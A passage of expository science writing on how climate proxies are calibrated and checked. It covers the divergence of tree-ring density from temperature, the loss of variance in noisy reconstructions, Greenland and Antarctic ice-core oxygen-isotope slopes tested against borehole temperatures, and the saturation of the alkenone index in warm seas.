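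Changing the curve shrank the residual trend from −1.49 to −0.90 degrees in the north and from −1.14 to −0.38 in the south. It barely altered the year-to-year correlations, as expected from a correction that changes slowly over a tree's life.

There is some reason to suspect that the team tried several curves and kept the one that removed the problem. In *Exploring potential drivers of divergence in tree-ring based temperature reconstructions* (2025), an earlier study of two areas in the Yukon, Kunz, Wilson and colleagues compared detrending methods and preferred the signal-free spline because it gave the most stable agreement with temperatures up to 2021. The decades in question had therefore already influenced the choice of method, and two of the nine Rocky Mountain sites are in the Yukon. But the procedure has a rationale that doesn't depend on the outcome, and it improved the trend most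 in the south, far from the Yukon.

In the Yukon study, the trees still followed temperature from year to year, and the divergence was mostly in the long-term trend. It was larger in blue intensity, a cheaper substitute for density based on how much light the wood reflects. The choice of temperature dataset mattered less than the detrending or the choice between daily maximum and minimum temperatures, although the thermometer record can matter a great deal at a single station such as Dawson.

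### A season for each site

The 1998 study compared all its trees with the average temperature of April to September. Kunz and colleagues looked for the months that mattered most at each site. These were May to August at the three northernmost sites and one in Montana, July and August at three others, and August alone at the two southernmost. With these seasons, the year-to-year correlations between density and temperature ranged from 0.64 to 0.76, compared with 0.40 to 0.67 for April to September.

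| Stage | Residual trend, north (°C) | Residual trend, south (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Hugershoff curve, April–September | −1.49 | −1.14 |
| Signal-free spline, April–September | −0.90 | −0.38 |
| Signal-free spline, best season for each site | −0.33 | −0.12 |

The two changes together removed almost four-fifths of the northern gap and nine-tenths of the southern one. They contributed about equally in the north, while the new curve accounted for most of the reduction in the south. These shares might differ if the team had changed the season before the curve. When the team merged the five northern sites into one record and compared it with the temperature of the whole region, the residual trend was only −0.09.

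All the figures in the table use daily maximum temperatures, which matched the tree rings better than daily means did at every site. Earlier research had suggested that this was because nights had warmed faster than days. Kunz and colleagues found no support for that explanation in the Rockies. At several sites, the advantage of maximum temperatures was greatest in the first half of the twentieth century, before the divergence.

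The choice of season needs a closer look, because the team made it with data from 1894 to 2020, which include the very decades under test. They reduced the danger by correlating year-to-year changes instead of the temperatures themselves. If the temperature in year t is a + bt + e(t), where b is a steady warming and e(t) is the weather of that year, then the change from the year before is

T(t) − T(t−1) = b + e(t) − e(t−1)

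The warming now appears only as the constant b, which does not affect a correlation, so the search could not favour a season merely because its long-term trend resembled that of the trees. The smaller residual trend is therefore evidence that density follows long-term warming better in the months whose year-to-year temperature changes affect it most.

However, the search could favour a season in which the trees had stayed sensitive. At the northern sites, correlations with spring and early-summer temperatures were weaker after the 1950s, while those with July and August temperatures held steady or rose. Kunz and colleagues write that the season used in 1998 was more relevant before the divergence than since. So the trees' response did change, and choosing the season with hindsight partly avoids the months in which it changed. A researcher choosing in 1950 might have picked a longer season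 and then seen the record diverge.

Scaling also affects the gap, because the temperature of a single month varies more than a six-month average. Suppose that April–September averages typically vary by 0.8 degrees and August temperatures by 1.6. After scaling, the same increase in wood density represents twice as much warming for August as for April–September. That is correct if the trees respond to August temperatures, but it means that changing the season can shrink the gap by changing the tree-ring estimate as well as the thermometer reading. The record is then also evidence about August, with little information about spring.

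In a stricter test, researchers would choose each season using only data from before 1951 and apply it unchanged to the later years. They could also test new sites, if they fixed the rule for choosing the season beforehand. Until one of these tests is done, the result is strong evidence that the original method exaggerated the divergence in these mountains, but weaker evidence that researchers who hadn't seen data from the recent decades would have avoided the exaggeration.

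### Drought in the southern Rockies

The southern sites had the smaller residual trend, but their trees tracked temperature less closely. Their year-to-year agreement with temperature weakened from the 1960s onwards. When the team merged the four sites, the correlation was no longer statistically significant in the 1980s and 1990s. A wrong choice of season can't explain this, because the agreement declined fairly evenly across all months.

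Drought probably can explain the gap between tree-based and measured temperatures. The team compared this gap with an index of soil moisture and found that the two had become more closely related. Tree-based estimates of summer temperature were much lower than thermometer readings during the droughts around 1960, in the 1980s and in the 2000s. The Dust Bowl drought of the 1930s had less effect. Since the 1970s, the same trees have also grown wider rings in wetter years, as one would expect if they were short of water.

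Yet the merged southern record had a slightly positive residual trend, so by that measure it rose slightly more than the warming would predict. Kunz and colleagues suggest that the wood became denser overall while its response to individual summers weakened. If so, the trend may match the warming partly by coincidence. When a record's year-to-year changes no longer follow temperature, there is little reason to trust its slower changes, even if it matches temperature in the final decades.

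### Which trees, and how fine a measurement

Most of the 1998 sites nearest to the new northern sites were also 221 to 822 metres lower, with summers that were probably 1 to 5 degrees warmer. Trees there were further from the treeline, so warming could more easily have stopped temperature from limiting their growth. Better detrending would not have corrected for that. Some of the divergence in the 1998 network may have been a real change in trees that were poorly placed for measuring temperature. The Rocky Mountain study also doesn't cover Siberia, where the 1998 network diverged most.

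The measuring instrument also matters. In *Resolution and Frequency-Dependent Climate Signals in an Arctic Tree-Ring Temperature Reconstruction* (2025), Edwards, Anchukaitis and colleagues studied wood from 57 white spruces at the Firth River in Alaska, near the northernmost of the nine sites. They photographed thin slices under a microscope instead of X-raying the wood, and measured almost 15 million cells. They averaged the cells in bands of different widths and took the densest band in each ring as that year's density.

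Many X-ray measurements have a resolution of around 80 micrometres. In 96 percent of the rings, the dense latewood was narrower than that, so a band 80 micrometres wide also took in less dense wood from earlier in the season. This lowered the measured density of narrow rings in particular, so the coarse record partly reflected ring width. Bands of 10 micrometres mostly avoided the problem, and the density measured with them correlated at 0.81 with temperatures from mid-July to mid-August over 1950–2021.

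The fine record also passed verification. Calibrated on 1986–2021 and checked on 1950–1985, it had an RE and a CE of 0.72. Calibrated on the earlier years and checked on the later, warmer ones, which is the test that matters most for divergence, it had an RE of 0.32 and a CE of 0.31. Edwards and colleagues chose the season by comparing windows of up to 91 days over all of 1950–2021, using the temperatures themselves rather than year-to-year changes. The recent warming could therefore have influenced their choice of season more than the one in the Rockies.

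The width of the band had a much larger effect on the temperatures reconstructed for earlier centuries. For 1150–1850, the average midsummer temperature was 7.3 °C in the fine record, 8.5 °C in the coarse one and 8.7 °C in an older X-ray record from the same river. If the fine record is right, recent warmth stands out considerably more. There is a good biological argument for the fine record, since the last cells to form in a ring are the most sensitive to temperature. The overlap with measured temperatures provides weaker support. The fine record agreed better with slow changes in temperature, but with only 72 years of data, none of the correlations for changes slower than about six years was statistically significant.

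Sampling can also create trends in the opposite direction. Researchers who want long records tend to take cores from large living trees, and Brienen, Gloor and Zuidema (2012), in *Detecting evidence for CO2 fertilization from tree ring studies*, showed that this practice can make growth seem to increase. Suppose half the trees in a forest always thicken by 1 centimetre a year and half by 0.5, and in the year 2000 a researcher samples only trees at least 50 centimetres thick. Among trees that sprouted in 1890, both kinds are large enough to be sampled, and their average growth is 0.75 centimetres a year. Among trees that sprouted in 1930, only the fast ones are large enough, so the average is 1 centimetre. Growth appears to have risen by a third, although each tree's growth rate stayed constant.

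Brienen and colleagues simulated this effect with growth rates from a tropical cedar in Bolivia. Simulated growth conditions stayed constant for 350 years, but samples of large trees showed growth almost doubling in recent decades. Real cedars thicker than 75 centimetres also showed a clear increase in growth, which disappeared when the team included the smaller trees. A second bias arises if fast-growing trees die younger. The oldest living trees are then mostly slow growers, so growth in the distant past looks too low. This bias was weaker in the simulations and depended on how quickly large trees die.

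These biases cannot explain the divergence, because they make recent growth look too high, whereas the northern trees grew less than expected. They could hide some of it. The biases apply mainly to studies of long-term growth that preserve differences between trees, and Brienen and colleagues exclude studies with flexible detrending from their criticism. They also mention that trees often grow slowly in the years before they die, so the dying trees in a sample of living ones can produce an apparent recent decline. Removing those trees might correct the record, but it also gives researchers another chance to discard trees whose rings look wrong.

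### Reconstructing a climate that is already known

Researchers can check a reconstruction over many centuries by using artificial proxies, which they make by adding noise to a climate model's temperatures at the places where real proxies exist. They give the reconstruction method only these proxies and the last century or so of simulated thermometer readings.

A least-squares reconstruction varies too little even when the relation between proxy and temperature never changes, and a short calculation gives the size of the loss. Let the proxy be P = T + noise, in degrees. The least-squares line that estimates T from P has the slope

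variance of T / (variance of T + variance of noise)

which equals r², the square of the correlation between the two. The slope is less than 1 because an unusually low proxy value is usually due partly to cold and partly to noise. For a single year this is the best estimate. Over a cold century, though, the noise averages out and the proxy falls by the full amount of the cooling, but the line still multiplies the fall by r².

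Matching the spread of the two series, as in the Rocky Mountain study, multiplies it by r instead. The table gives the result for a century that was really 1 degree colder than the calibration period.

| Share of noise in the proxy's variance | Correlation r | Cooling found by regression (°C) | Cooling found by matching the spread (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
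| Three quarters | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The same arithmetic applies to a warm period after the calibration. With a correlation of 0.7 and matched spreads, 1.1 degrees of warming would leave a gap of about 0.33 degrees even if the trees had not changed. The gap that remained in the northern Rockies after the change of season happens to be the same size. Averaging several sites cancels some of the noise and should make the gap smaller, as it was in the merged northern record. Some of the reported divergence may therefore be an ordinary result of using noisy proxies when the climate is warmer than it was during calibration.

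Researchers came to dispute how large the loss is in practice. In a study published in 2004, a team used a simulation of the past thousand years to test the method behind the "hockey stick", a reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere temperature with a long, fairly flat past and a sharp recent rise. When noise made up half of the artificial proxies' variance, the method recovered only about a fifth of the century-scale variation. The team concluded that real temperatures might have varied at least twice as much as reconstructions indicated.

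Wahl, Ritson and Ammann objected in *Comment on "Reconstructing Past Climate from Noisy Data"* (2006) that the experiment had tested a different method from the hockey stick's, because its calibration first removed the long-term trend from the data. (This is separate from removing a tree's age trend.) Removing a warming trend lowers the slope because it reduces the variance of temperature in the calibration period. If temperature and noise both have a variance of 1, the formula gives a slope of 0.5. If a warming trend raises the temperature variance to 3, the slope becomes 0.75 and the loss is halved. According to Wahl and colleagues, later calculations with the trend left in, and with noise-free proxies, showed a loss of at most about 0.2 degrees in a simulation whose temperatures ranged over 1.3 degrees.

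In *Response to Comment on "Reconstructing Past Climate from Noisy Data"* (2006), von Storch, Zorita and colleagues conceded that their experiment had not tested the original method. They repeated the experiment in two climate models, with the trend left in and with noise making up 75 percent of the variance. The loss was smaller but still clear in both models. It grew again when the noise persisted from one year to the next, as it may in real proxies.

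They also had an argument for removing the trend, which was that proxies can contain trends unrelated to climate. If trees grew faster throughout the twentieth century for some other reason, a calibration that includes the trend attributes the extra growth to warmth. Keeping the trend therefore reduces one error but risks another, and which is worse depends on whether the proxy's trend came from temperature. Correlations within the overlap can't show whether it did, because two series that both rise will correlate whatever the reason.

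Wahl and colleagues argued that a real researcher would have noticed the faulty version, because its estimates were visibly too flat in the calibration and verification periods. Von Storch and colleagues replied that the usual score, reduction of error (RE), would not have revealed the fault. In one model, the faulty version had an RE between 0.26 and 0.61, while the published hockey stick had an RE of 0.53 for its network going back to 1600. In the other model, the faulty and correct versions had almost the same range of scores. A plot of the estimates against the temperatures would have been more informative than the score.

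The simulation also had a fault. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, pointed out that it started from a climate adjusted to 372 parts per million of carbon dioxide, about the level of the early 2000s. A model that starts too warm for the Middle Ages drifts colder for reasons unrelated to the simulated history. The Potsdam Institute's critical commentary *Some comments on the Response by von Storch et al. (2006a)* states that the team later had to concede that this drift was major. The drift makes that model's estimate of the loss less reliable, but the second model also showed a loss.

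*Climate models as a test bed for climate reconstruction methods* (Smerdon, 2012) reviewed many such experiments, and their results were mixed. With realistic noise, some methods recovered the hemisphere's average temperature well, while others lost much of its variation. Two methods performed very differently on artificial proxies but gave very similar reconstructions from real ones, which suggests that the artificial proxies lacked something important. In one test, the hemispheric average was close to the truth even though some regions were wrong by more than a degree. Another test produced regional errors of that size even though the RE was positive everywhere.

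Smerdon describes most of these tests as best cases. Their artificial proxies were usually local temperature plus random noise, with a linear relation that never changed, so they could not diverge. The tests can therefore measure how much a method loses when the relation is stable, but a real reconstruction also carries the risk that the relation changes.

### Fifteen teams with the same trees

Method also matters when the data are fixed. In an experiment published in 2021, fifteen research groups received the same ring-width measurements from nine regions of the Northern Hemisphere. Working independently, each group had to produce the most reliable reconstruction it could of summer temperatures over the past two thousand years. All of the groups had experience with such reconstructions.

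The groups made different choices at nearly every step. Nine groups used all nine regions, five groups used seven regions, and one group used five. Some discarded short tree-ring series, and one kept only 200 series from each region. Eleven calibrated against June to August temperatures, while the others chose different summer months. No two groups used the same temperature series.

The average of the fifteen reconstructions correlated at nearly 0.8 with measured temperatures and passed verification, with a CE between 0.23 and 0.45 depending on the period. But the individual reconstructions ranged from 0.38 to 3.36 degrees below the 1961–1990 level for the summer of 536, the coldest on average, and from 0.22 to 1.67 degrees above it for 2012, the warmest on average. In nine of the fifteen, the warmest summer of the two millennia fell between 1994 and 2016.

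The divergence varied just as much. In the 1990s, three reconstructions followed the measured warming very closely, and three others came out about 0.4 degrees too cold. The reconstructions used the same trees, so the analysts' choices determined whether the recent decades showed a divergence.

One of the three groups whose reconstructions followed the warming had included thermometer readings in its own, so the agreement with thermometers is no surprise. That group and another of the three had also detrended each tree separately, which probably removed some of the slow changes in earlier centuries. The researchers who ran the experiment warned against choosing a detrending method only by its performance in the calibration period. Their warning also applies to the Rocky Mountain study, which fits a spline to each tree separately. The study uses the signal-free procedure to protect slow changes,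 but good agreement after 1950 does not show that it preserved those around the year 1200.

The organisers recommend using the average of such a set as the best estimate and its range as a measure of the uncertainty from analysts' choices. Where the range looks widest depends partly on the period used to align the reconstructions. They differ most in the sixth century when aligned on 1961–1990, but aligning them on the cold years 536–565 reduces that difference and increases the one in the twentieth century. The range also leaves out any error shared by all fifteen groups. They all relied on trees from four of the regions, so if those trees had responded weakly to heat in some medieval century, all fifteen reconstructions would contain the resulting error.

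## Greenland ice cores and the temperature of the last ice age

Researchers can find an error shared by all tree-ring reconstructions only with evidence that doesn't come from trees. Since the 1990s, they have had independent evidence to check another proxy, the chemistry of old snow in central Greenland. The ice deep inside the ice sheet is still colder because of the last ice age, and researchers can measure its temperature with a thermometer. These measurements showed that the snow chemistry, as then calibrated, captured only about half of the ice-age cooling.

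### Heavy oxygen in snow

About one oxygen atom in 500 is oxygen-18, which is heavier than the common oxygen-16. Water molecules that contain oxygen-18 condense slightly more readily. As air carries vapour from warm oceans towards the poles, it cools and can hold less vapour, so it loses water as rain and snow, which remove a disproportionate share of the heavy molecules. The colder the air gets, the less oxygen-18 is left in its vapour, so snow in cold places contains less oxygen-18 than snow in milder ones.

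Researchers express the amount as δ18O, the difference from ocean water in parts per thousand (per mil):

δ18O = 1000 × (R / R_ocean − 1)

Here R is the ratio of oxygen-18 to oxygen-16. Recent snow near the highest point of the Greenland ice sheet has a δ18O of about −35, so its ratio is 3.5 percent lower than the ocean's.

Boyle (1997), in *Cool tropical temperatures shift the global δ18O-T relationship*, explains the process with a simple model called Rayleigh distillation. If the air has kept a fraction f of its original vapour, the ratio in that vapour is

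R = R₀ × f^(α − 1)

where R₀ is the ratio at the start and α measures how strongly condensation favours the heavy molecules. If α is 1.01, vapour in air that has lost 90 percent of its water is about 23 per mil lighter than at the start, and after a loss of 95 percent it is about 30 per mil lighter. In real air α changes with temperature, and snow crystals grow too fast for the model to hold exactly, so researchers measure the relation between δ18O and temperature instead of calculating it.

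### Using places in place of times

Between sites in Greenland today, δ18O falls by about 0.7 per mil for each degree that temperature falls, a rate called the spatial slope. In *Validity of the temperature reconstruction from water isotopes in ice cores*, Jouzel, Alley and colleagues (1997) describe a similar linear relation throughout the middle and high latitudes.

Converting an ice core's δ18O record to temperature requires the temporal slope, which is the change in δ18O at a single site when that site warms or cools by one degree. Researchers had no thermometer readings from the ice age, so they used the spatial slope instead, which comes from comparing δ18O and temperature across sites rather than over time. Researchers calibrate many sea-floor proxies in the same way because it gives them a wide range of temperatures. In Greenland, temperatures today differ between sites by far more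 than any one site has warmed or cooled since thermometer records began.

The method assumes that a site in a colder age resembles a colder site today. But sites in Greenland today share oceans and much the same storm tracks, and an ice age can alter both. Because these factors hardly vary from site to site today, they have little effect on the spatial slope, however many sites researchers sample.

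### The cold that remains in the ice

Each year's snow buries earlier snow, and heat moves through ice very slowly. In 1995 a team lowered a thermometer down the hole left by the Greenland Ice Core Project (GRIP), a European drilling project at the summit of the ice sheet. Between about 1,200 and 2,000 metres down, the ice was still unusually cold because of the ice age.

Researchers recover past temperatures from a borehole's temperature profile by using a computer model of how ice and heat move. They give the model a history of surface temperature, calculate the profile that this history would have produced by now, and adjust the history until the result matches the measurements. Heat spreads through the ice over time, which blurs the details. With thermometers accurate to five thousandths of a degree, researchers can detect a one-degree change that lasted 50 years only if it happened within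 about the last 150 years. If it lasted 1,000 years, they can detect it as far back as about 5,000 years ago. Researchers can therefore use boreholes to estimate long-term average temperatures, but not the temperatures of individual ice-age summers.

Borehole and δ18O temperature reconstructions have different sources of error. A borehole reconstruction can go wrong if its model has the wrong values for heat flow from the rock below, past snowfall or ice movement. δ18O can give the wrong temperature if the vapour came from a different sea or the snow fell in different months. Heat passes between the air and the surface all year, whether or not it snows, so a change in the snowy season does not bias a borehole reconstruction the way it biases δ18O.

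The first test used a shallow hole, 217 metres deep, at the American site GISP2, 28 kilometres west of GRIP. The team assumed that temperature had varied linearly with δ18O for 1,340 years and searched for the line that best reproduced the measured temperature profile. The best slope, published in 1994, was 0.53 per mil per degree, with a 95 percent range of 0.44 to 0.69. Earlier estimates, mostly from spatial comparisons, ranged from 0.57 to 0.70, so the calibration seemed to hold over time as well.

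But half the weight in this test fell on the years after 1730. The team concluded that its slope applied to at least the last five or six centuries, which does not reach nearly as far back as the ice age. Temperatures in central Greenland changed by only about a degree over those centuries.

The deep holes made it possible to test the calibration on the ice age, and it failed. Cuffey, Clow and colleagues (1995), in *Large arctic temperature change at the Wisconsin-Holocene glacial transition*, found that central Greenland had warmed by about 15 °C from average ice-age conditions, and that the coldest periods had been about 21 °C colder than today. At GRIP, Johnsen, Dahl-Jensen and colleagues (1995), in *Greenland palaeotemperatures derived from GRIP bore hole temperature*, found a warming of 22 °C from the late ice age to the early part of the present warm period.

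The size of the error is easy to calculate. At GISP2, δ18O is about −35.0 in recent snow and −41.3 in ice from a cold period a little over 38,000 years ago, a difference of 6.3 per mil. Boyle gives 0.70 as the modern spatial slope and 0.35 as the slope that best fits the borehole:

6.3 / 0.70 = 9 degrees of cooling

6.3 / 0.35 = 18 degrees of cooling

Cuffey and Clow (1997), in *Temperature, accumulation, and ice sheet elevation in central Greenland*, then allowed the slope to differ between periods. Their calibration implies about 0.47 per mil per degree for the last 500 years, 0.25 from 500 to 8,000 years ago and 0.33 before that. The test in the shallow hole had mainly covered the period when the earlier calibration was most accurate.

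These analyses still took the timing and shape of the temperature changes from δ18O and used the borehole only to set their size. A 1998 analysis of the GRIP hole avoided this by testing 3.3 million combinations of temperature history and heat flow from the rock, without fitting a curve to the isotopes. It found that the coldest part of the ice age, about 25,000 years ago, was 23 ± 2 degrees colder than the present. The analysis still had to assume how snowfall and ice flow had varied with temperature, but an error in δ18O could no longer determine the result.

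### The missing winter snow

Researchers had several possible explanations. The vapour might have come from a different, perhaps colder, part of the ocean, or taken another route through the atmosphere. A smaller share of the snow might have fallen in winter. Or the temperature difference between the surface and the clouds, where snow forms, might have changed.

Many of them favoured the winter snow. In an invented example, suppose the warm half of the year averages −20 °C, the cold half averages −45 °C, and equal amounts of snow fall in each. The average temperature during snowfall is −32.5 °C, the same as the annual average. In an ice age both halves become 15 degrees colder, and the share of snow that falls in the cold half drops to a fifth. The average temperature during snowfall is now

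0.8 × (−35) + 0.2 × (−60) = −40 °C

That is 7.5 degrees colder than before, although the site has cooled by 15 degrees. The chemistry of each snowfall still reflects its temperature correctly, but most of the winters are missing from the ice core. This is the same problem as selective labels, because the weather determines which days leave a sample.

Boyle objected that explanations like this one were ad hoc. Nobody could yet specify how the snowy season or the source of the vapour had changed, so researchers inferred the change from the discrepancy it was supposed to explain. He argued that if such explanations were right, δ18O would be unreliable wherever there was no borehole to correct it.

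He proposed that the slope had stayed the same but the line had shifted, because the warm oceans that supply most of the atmosphere's vapour had been about 5 degrees colder. Air that starts out colder holds less vapour, so it loses a smaller share of its water before it reaches a given polar temperature, and the snow keeps more heavy oxygen. If Greenland cooled by 14 degrees, a slope of 0.69 per mil per degree predicts a fall in δ18O of 9.7 per mil. The colder start offsets 5 × 0.69, or about 3.5 per mil, of that fall. The ocean was also about 1 per mil heavier, because the ice sheets stored water with less heavy oxygen. That leaves a fall of 5.2 per mil over 14 degrees, or 0.37 per mil per degree, almost exactly the borehole value.

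Boyle admitted that the close agreement might be misleading because his assumptions were so simple. Researchers at the time also disagreed about whether the tropical oceans had cooled that much. But his explanation would have made δ18O usable again wherever the temperature of the tropical sea was known. It could also be tested, because it required the line to have shifted by the same amount at every ice-age site in the world.

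Stronger temperature inversions may also have contributed. These occur when the surface of an ice sheet is much colder than the air above it, as it often is in winter. Cuffey and Clow roughly estimated that stronger inversions could account for 6 degrees of the ice-age cooling at the surface, and thought even this was probably too much. That part of the cooling would hardly have affected snow that formed higher up.

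### Nitrogen in trapped air

Air bubbles in the ice provide another check. The top several tens of metres of an ice sheet are firn, compacted snow that air can still move through. When the surface warms suddenly, the bottom of the firn stays cold for a long time, and nitrogen molecules containing the heavy isotope nitrogen-15 drift towards the cold end. Bubbles that close there trap the excess nitrogen-15, and the size of the excess indicates how much the surface warmed. The source of the vapour and the season of the snowfall don't directly affect this excess.

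Guillevic, Bazin and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial gradients of temperature, accumulation and δ18O-ice in Greenland*, applied the method to three sudden warmings between about 42,000 and 38,000 years ago, using four ice cores. The temporal slopes ranged from 0.34 to 0.63 per mil per degree. They used a spatial slope of 0.80, a newer figure than Boyle's.

| Site | Rise in δ18O (per mil) | Warming by the spatial slope (°C) | Warming by nitrogen (°C) | Temporal slope |
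|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEM, northwest Greenland | 5.57 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 0.63 |
| NGRIP, north Greenland | 4.68 | 5.9 | 10.4 | 0.45 |
| GISP2, central Greenland | 4.21 | 5.3 | 11.1 | 0.38 |

The spatial slope gives too little warming at every site and puts the sites in the wrong order. δ18O rose most at NEEM, where the temperature rose least, so no single corrected slope for Greenland would correct the order. The nitrogen estimates are uncertain by about 0.6 degrees at NEEM and GISP2, so the difference between those two is well established. The uncertainty at NGRIP is 1.5 degrees, so it could belong elsewhere in the order.

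The pattern fits the winter-snow explanation. NEEM gets most of its snow in summer, so it had less winter snow to lose in cold periods, and its slope should have changed least. In central Greenland, where snow now falls all year, the effect should have been larger. In climate models, Greenland's snowfall also shifts towards summer under ice-age conditions. At NGRIP, several kinds of dust and salt peak in the same layer of each year's ice during cold periods but in different seasons during warm ones. If little snow fell in winter, a year's dust could have collected on the surface in a single layer, although a change in the winds might also explain it.

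Guillevic and colleagues thought Boyle's effect was probably secondary. Hydrogen isotopes, which reflect where the vapour evaporated, suggested that its source had moved south in cold periods. That would have increased the contrast between source and site and raised the slope instead of lowering it.

The nitrogen method also has a calibration problem, because it relies on a model of how snow compacts that researchers developed on modern snow. To match the data, Guillevic and colleagues had to assume 26 to 40 percent less snowfall than an ice-flow model indicated. This assumption changed their estimates of the average temperature but not of the sudden warmings. They also mention evidence that dust, which was plentiful in the ice age, makes snow compact faster, an effect their model leaves out.

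### The opposite error in Antarctica

For a long time researchers thought that Antarctica did not have this problem. Delaygue, Jouzel and colleagues (2000), in *Validity of the isotopic thermometer in central Antarctica*, concluded that changes in the season of snowfall and the origin of the vapour had only a limited effect there. In 2003, Jouzel, Vimeux and colleagues, in *Magnitude of isotope/temperature scaling for interpretation of central Antarctic ice cores*, argued that the spatial slope could probably be used in place of the temporal one on the high plateau of East Antarctica. They expected true temperature changes to be between 10 percent smaller and 30 percent larger than the usual estimates. Greenland lies beside a shifting boundary between polar and milder air, which could easily change when its snow falls, while central Antarctica is far from any such boundary.

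At the time nobody had an independent measurement of ice-age temperature in East Antarctica. Buizert, Fudge and colleagues supplied one in 2021 in *Antarctic surface temperature and elevation during the Last Glacial Maximum*, using two methods and data from seven ice cores. They modelled borehole temperatures at two East Antarctic sites. At all seven sites, they also compared the ages of the trapped air and the ice around it. Air can circulate in firn, the compacting snow above the ice, until the bubbles close, so the trapped air is younger than the surrounding ice. The age difference grows when low temperatures and light snowfall slow the compaction.

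At Dome C, a drilling site on the Antarctic plateau, the usual calibration gave an ice-age cooling of about 9 degrees, and a 2003 estimate put the true figure between 8.1 and 11.7 degrees. Borehole temperatures gave 5.5 degrees, with a 95 percent range of 3.1 to 6.9. Low snowfall makes Antarctic borehole estimates less precise than Greenland's, but estimates from trapped air agreed with them within the uncertainties.

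Temporal slopes in East Antarctica were between 0.9 and 1.4, compared with a spatial slope of 0.80. The spatial slope therefore overestimates the cooling in East Antarctica, whereas in Greenland it underestimates it by about half. It works well at the two West Antarctic sites, which cooled by about 10 degrees. A fall in δ18O of about 6.3 per mil corresponds to 18 degrees of cooling at GISP2 but only 5.5 at Dome C. Doubling the Antarctic estimate to match the Greenland correction would have made it much less accurate.

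This also counts against Boyle's proposal as a complete explanation. A shift of the same size everywhere would make δ18O understate the cooling in Antarctica too, unless some other change there more than made up for it.

Buizert and colleagues suggest that the inversion changed. Between Antarctic sites today, a one-degree difference at the surface corresponds to a difference of only about 0.65 degrees in the air where the snow forms. A spatial slope of 0.80 per mil per degree at the surface is therefore 0.80 / 0.65, or 1.23, per mil per degree in that air. At Dome C, a fall of 6.3 per mil then means that the air where the snow forms cooled by about 5.1 degrees. If today's ratio had held through time, the surface would have cooled by 7.9 degrees. The measured surface cooling of 5.5 degrees implies that the surface and the air above it cooled by nearly the same amount. The ratio was above 0.65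 in about 79 percent of the climate-model results they examined, but it ranged from 0.48 to 1.3. The model results therefore show that the explanation is possible but do not confirm it.

West Antarctica cooled roughly 6 degrees more than the East, mostly because of changes in the height of the ice. Air trapped in the ice indicates that the surface was roughly 300 metres higher than now in the West and 120 metres lower in the central East. At 12 degrees per kilometre, that difference in height accounts for 5 of the 6 degrees.

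Later research has tried to explain why the slopes differ. Liu, He and colleagues (2023) derived equations that connect the spatial and temporal slopes and applied them to Antarctica's warming at the end of the ice age. Casado (2026) reports spatial slopes of about 0.8 to 1.2 in Antarctic surface snow, but only 0.3 to 0.6 in samples of falling snow, which researchers mostly use to study changes over time. To test whether the gap was an artefact of comparing decades of accumulated snow with single snowfalls, the team measured water vapour along a 3,500-kilometre route across East Antarctica and combined the results with data from fixed stations and climate models. According to *Lasers shine new light on the 70-year-old puzzle*, a summary from the French climate laboratory LSCE, the difference is real and comes from how the atmosphere circulates and carries moisture.

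At Dome C, calibrating on changes through time at one place gives slopes of 0.3 to 0.6, which would imply that the fall of 6.3 per mil represents 10 to 21 degrees of cooling, further from the borehole's 5.5 than the spatial estimate was. Snow varies from day to day for different reasons than it varies between an ice age and the present. Casado, Orsi and Landais (2017), in *On the limits of climate reconstruction from water stable isotopes*, recommend matching the calibration to the kind of change under study, with borehole temperatures for the end of an ice age and nitrogen for sudden warmings.

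## Sea-floor sediments and conditions with no modern equivalent

Researchers who study ocean mud cannot check their temperature estimates against borehole measurements, and their records barely overlap with thermometer readings. In much of the open ocean, mud builds up by only a few centimetres in a thousand years. At two centimetres per thousand years, a 150-year thermometer record corresponds to the top three millimetres, which burrowing animals have mixed with much older mud.

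Researchers therefore calibrate most sediment proxies across places instead of over time, as they did with the spatial slope in Greenland ice. They collect core tops, the uppermost mud from many parts of the sea floor, and relate the mud's chemistry or fossils to the temperature of the water above. *A TEX86 surface sediment database and extended Bayesian calibration* (Tierney and Tingley, 2015) compiles 1,095 measurements for one proxy. Alternatively, researchers can grow the organisms in a laboratory at known temperatures.

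The warmest parts of today's open ocean average about 30 °C over the year, and some ancient seas were hotter. Laboratory tanks can be heated above 30 °C, but a strain grown in a tank may not respond like a whole community in the sea.

### A ratio that cannot exceed one

Some single-celled algae make alkenones, chain molecules that can survive in mud for millions of years. In warmer water, the algae make more of the 37-carbon alkenone with two double bonds and less of the one with three. Researchers express the balance as an index:

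UK′37 = [C37:2] / ([C37:2] + [C37:3])

The square brackets stand for concentrations, and the number after each colon is the number of double bonds. McClymont (2020), in *Lessons from a high-CO2 world*, lists two straight-line calibrations, with T in °C:

UK′37 = 0.034T + 0.039 (laboratory cultures of one alga)

UK′37 = 0.033T + 0.044 (core tops from 60°S to 60°N)

The culture and core-top lines nearly coincide, although the first comes from warming living algae and the second from comparing sediments from different places. This agreement is a good reason to trust the index in temperate water. But the index cannot exceed 1, its value when a sample contains no alkenone with three double bonds. The culture line reaches 1 at 28.3 °C and the core-top line at 29.0 °C, so sediments from seas at 31 °C and 35 °C could have the same index value.

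The index also becomes less sensitive to temperature before it reaches its limit. In *BAYSPLINE* (2018), a calibration that uses more than 1,300 core tops, the curve starts to flatten at about 24 °C, and its slope falls by nearly half as the index approaches 1. Halving the slope doubles the temperature error caused by the same scatter in the index.

BAYSPLINE is a Bayesian calibration, which starts from a broad range of plausible temperatures, called a prior, and narrows it using the data. Tierney, Haywood and colleagues (2019), in *Pliocene Warmth Consistent With Greenhouse Gas Forcing*, report that with this calibration an index of 1, the limit, corresponds to 30.4 ± 5.5 °C at two standard deviations. That error is about twice the proxy's typical error, which is ±1.4 °C at one standard deviation, or ±2.8 °C at two, according to Novak, Caballero-Gill and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting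 a systematic bias in an ocean drilling project*.

Today's ocean, unlike the overlap for the invented tree that grew best at 12 °C, includes conditions warm enough to show the curve bending, so the calibration can allow for it. The upper part of the range still depends on assumptions about hotter water and on the prior, the analyst's starting assumption. McClymont set the prior's standard deviation to 10 at most sites but to a tighter 5 where the index was high, as the calibration's developers recommend. The prior therefore has more influence at the high-index sites, where the sediment provides less information.

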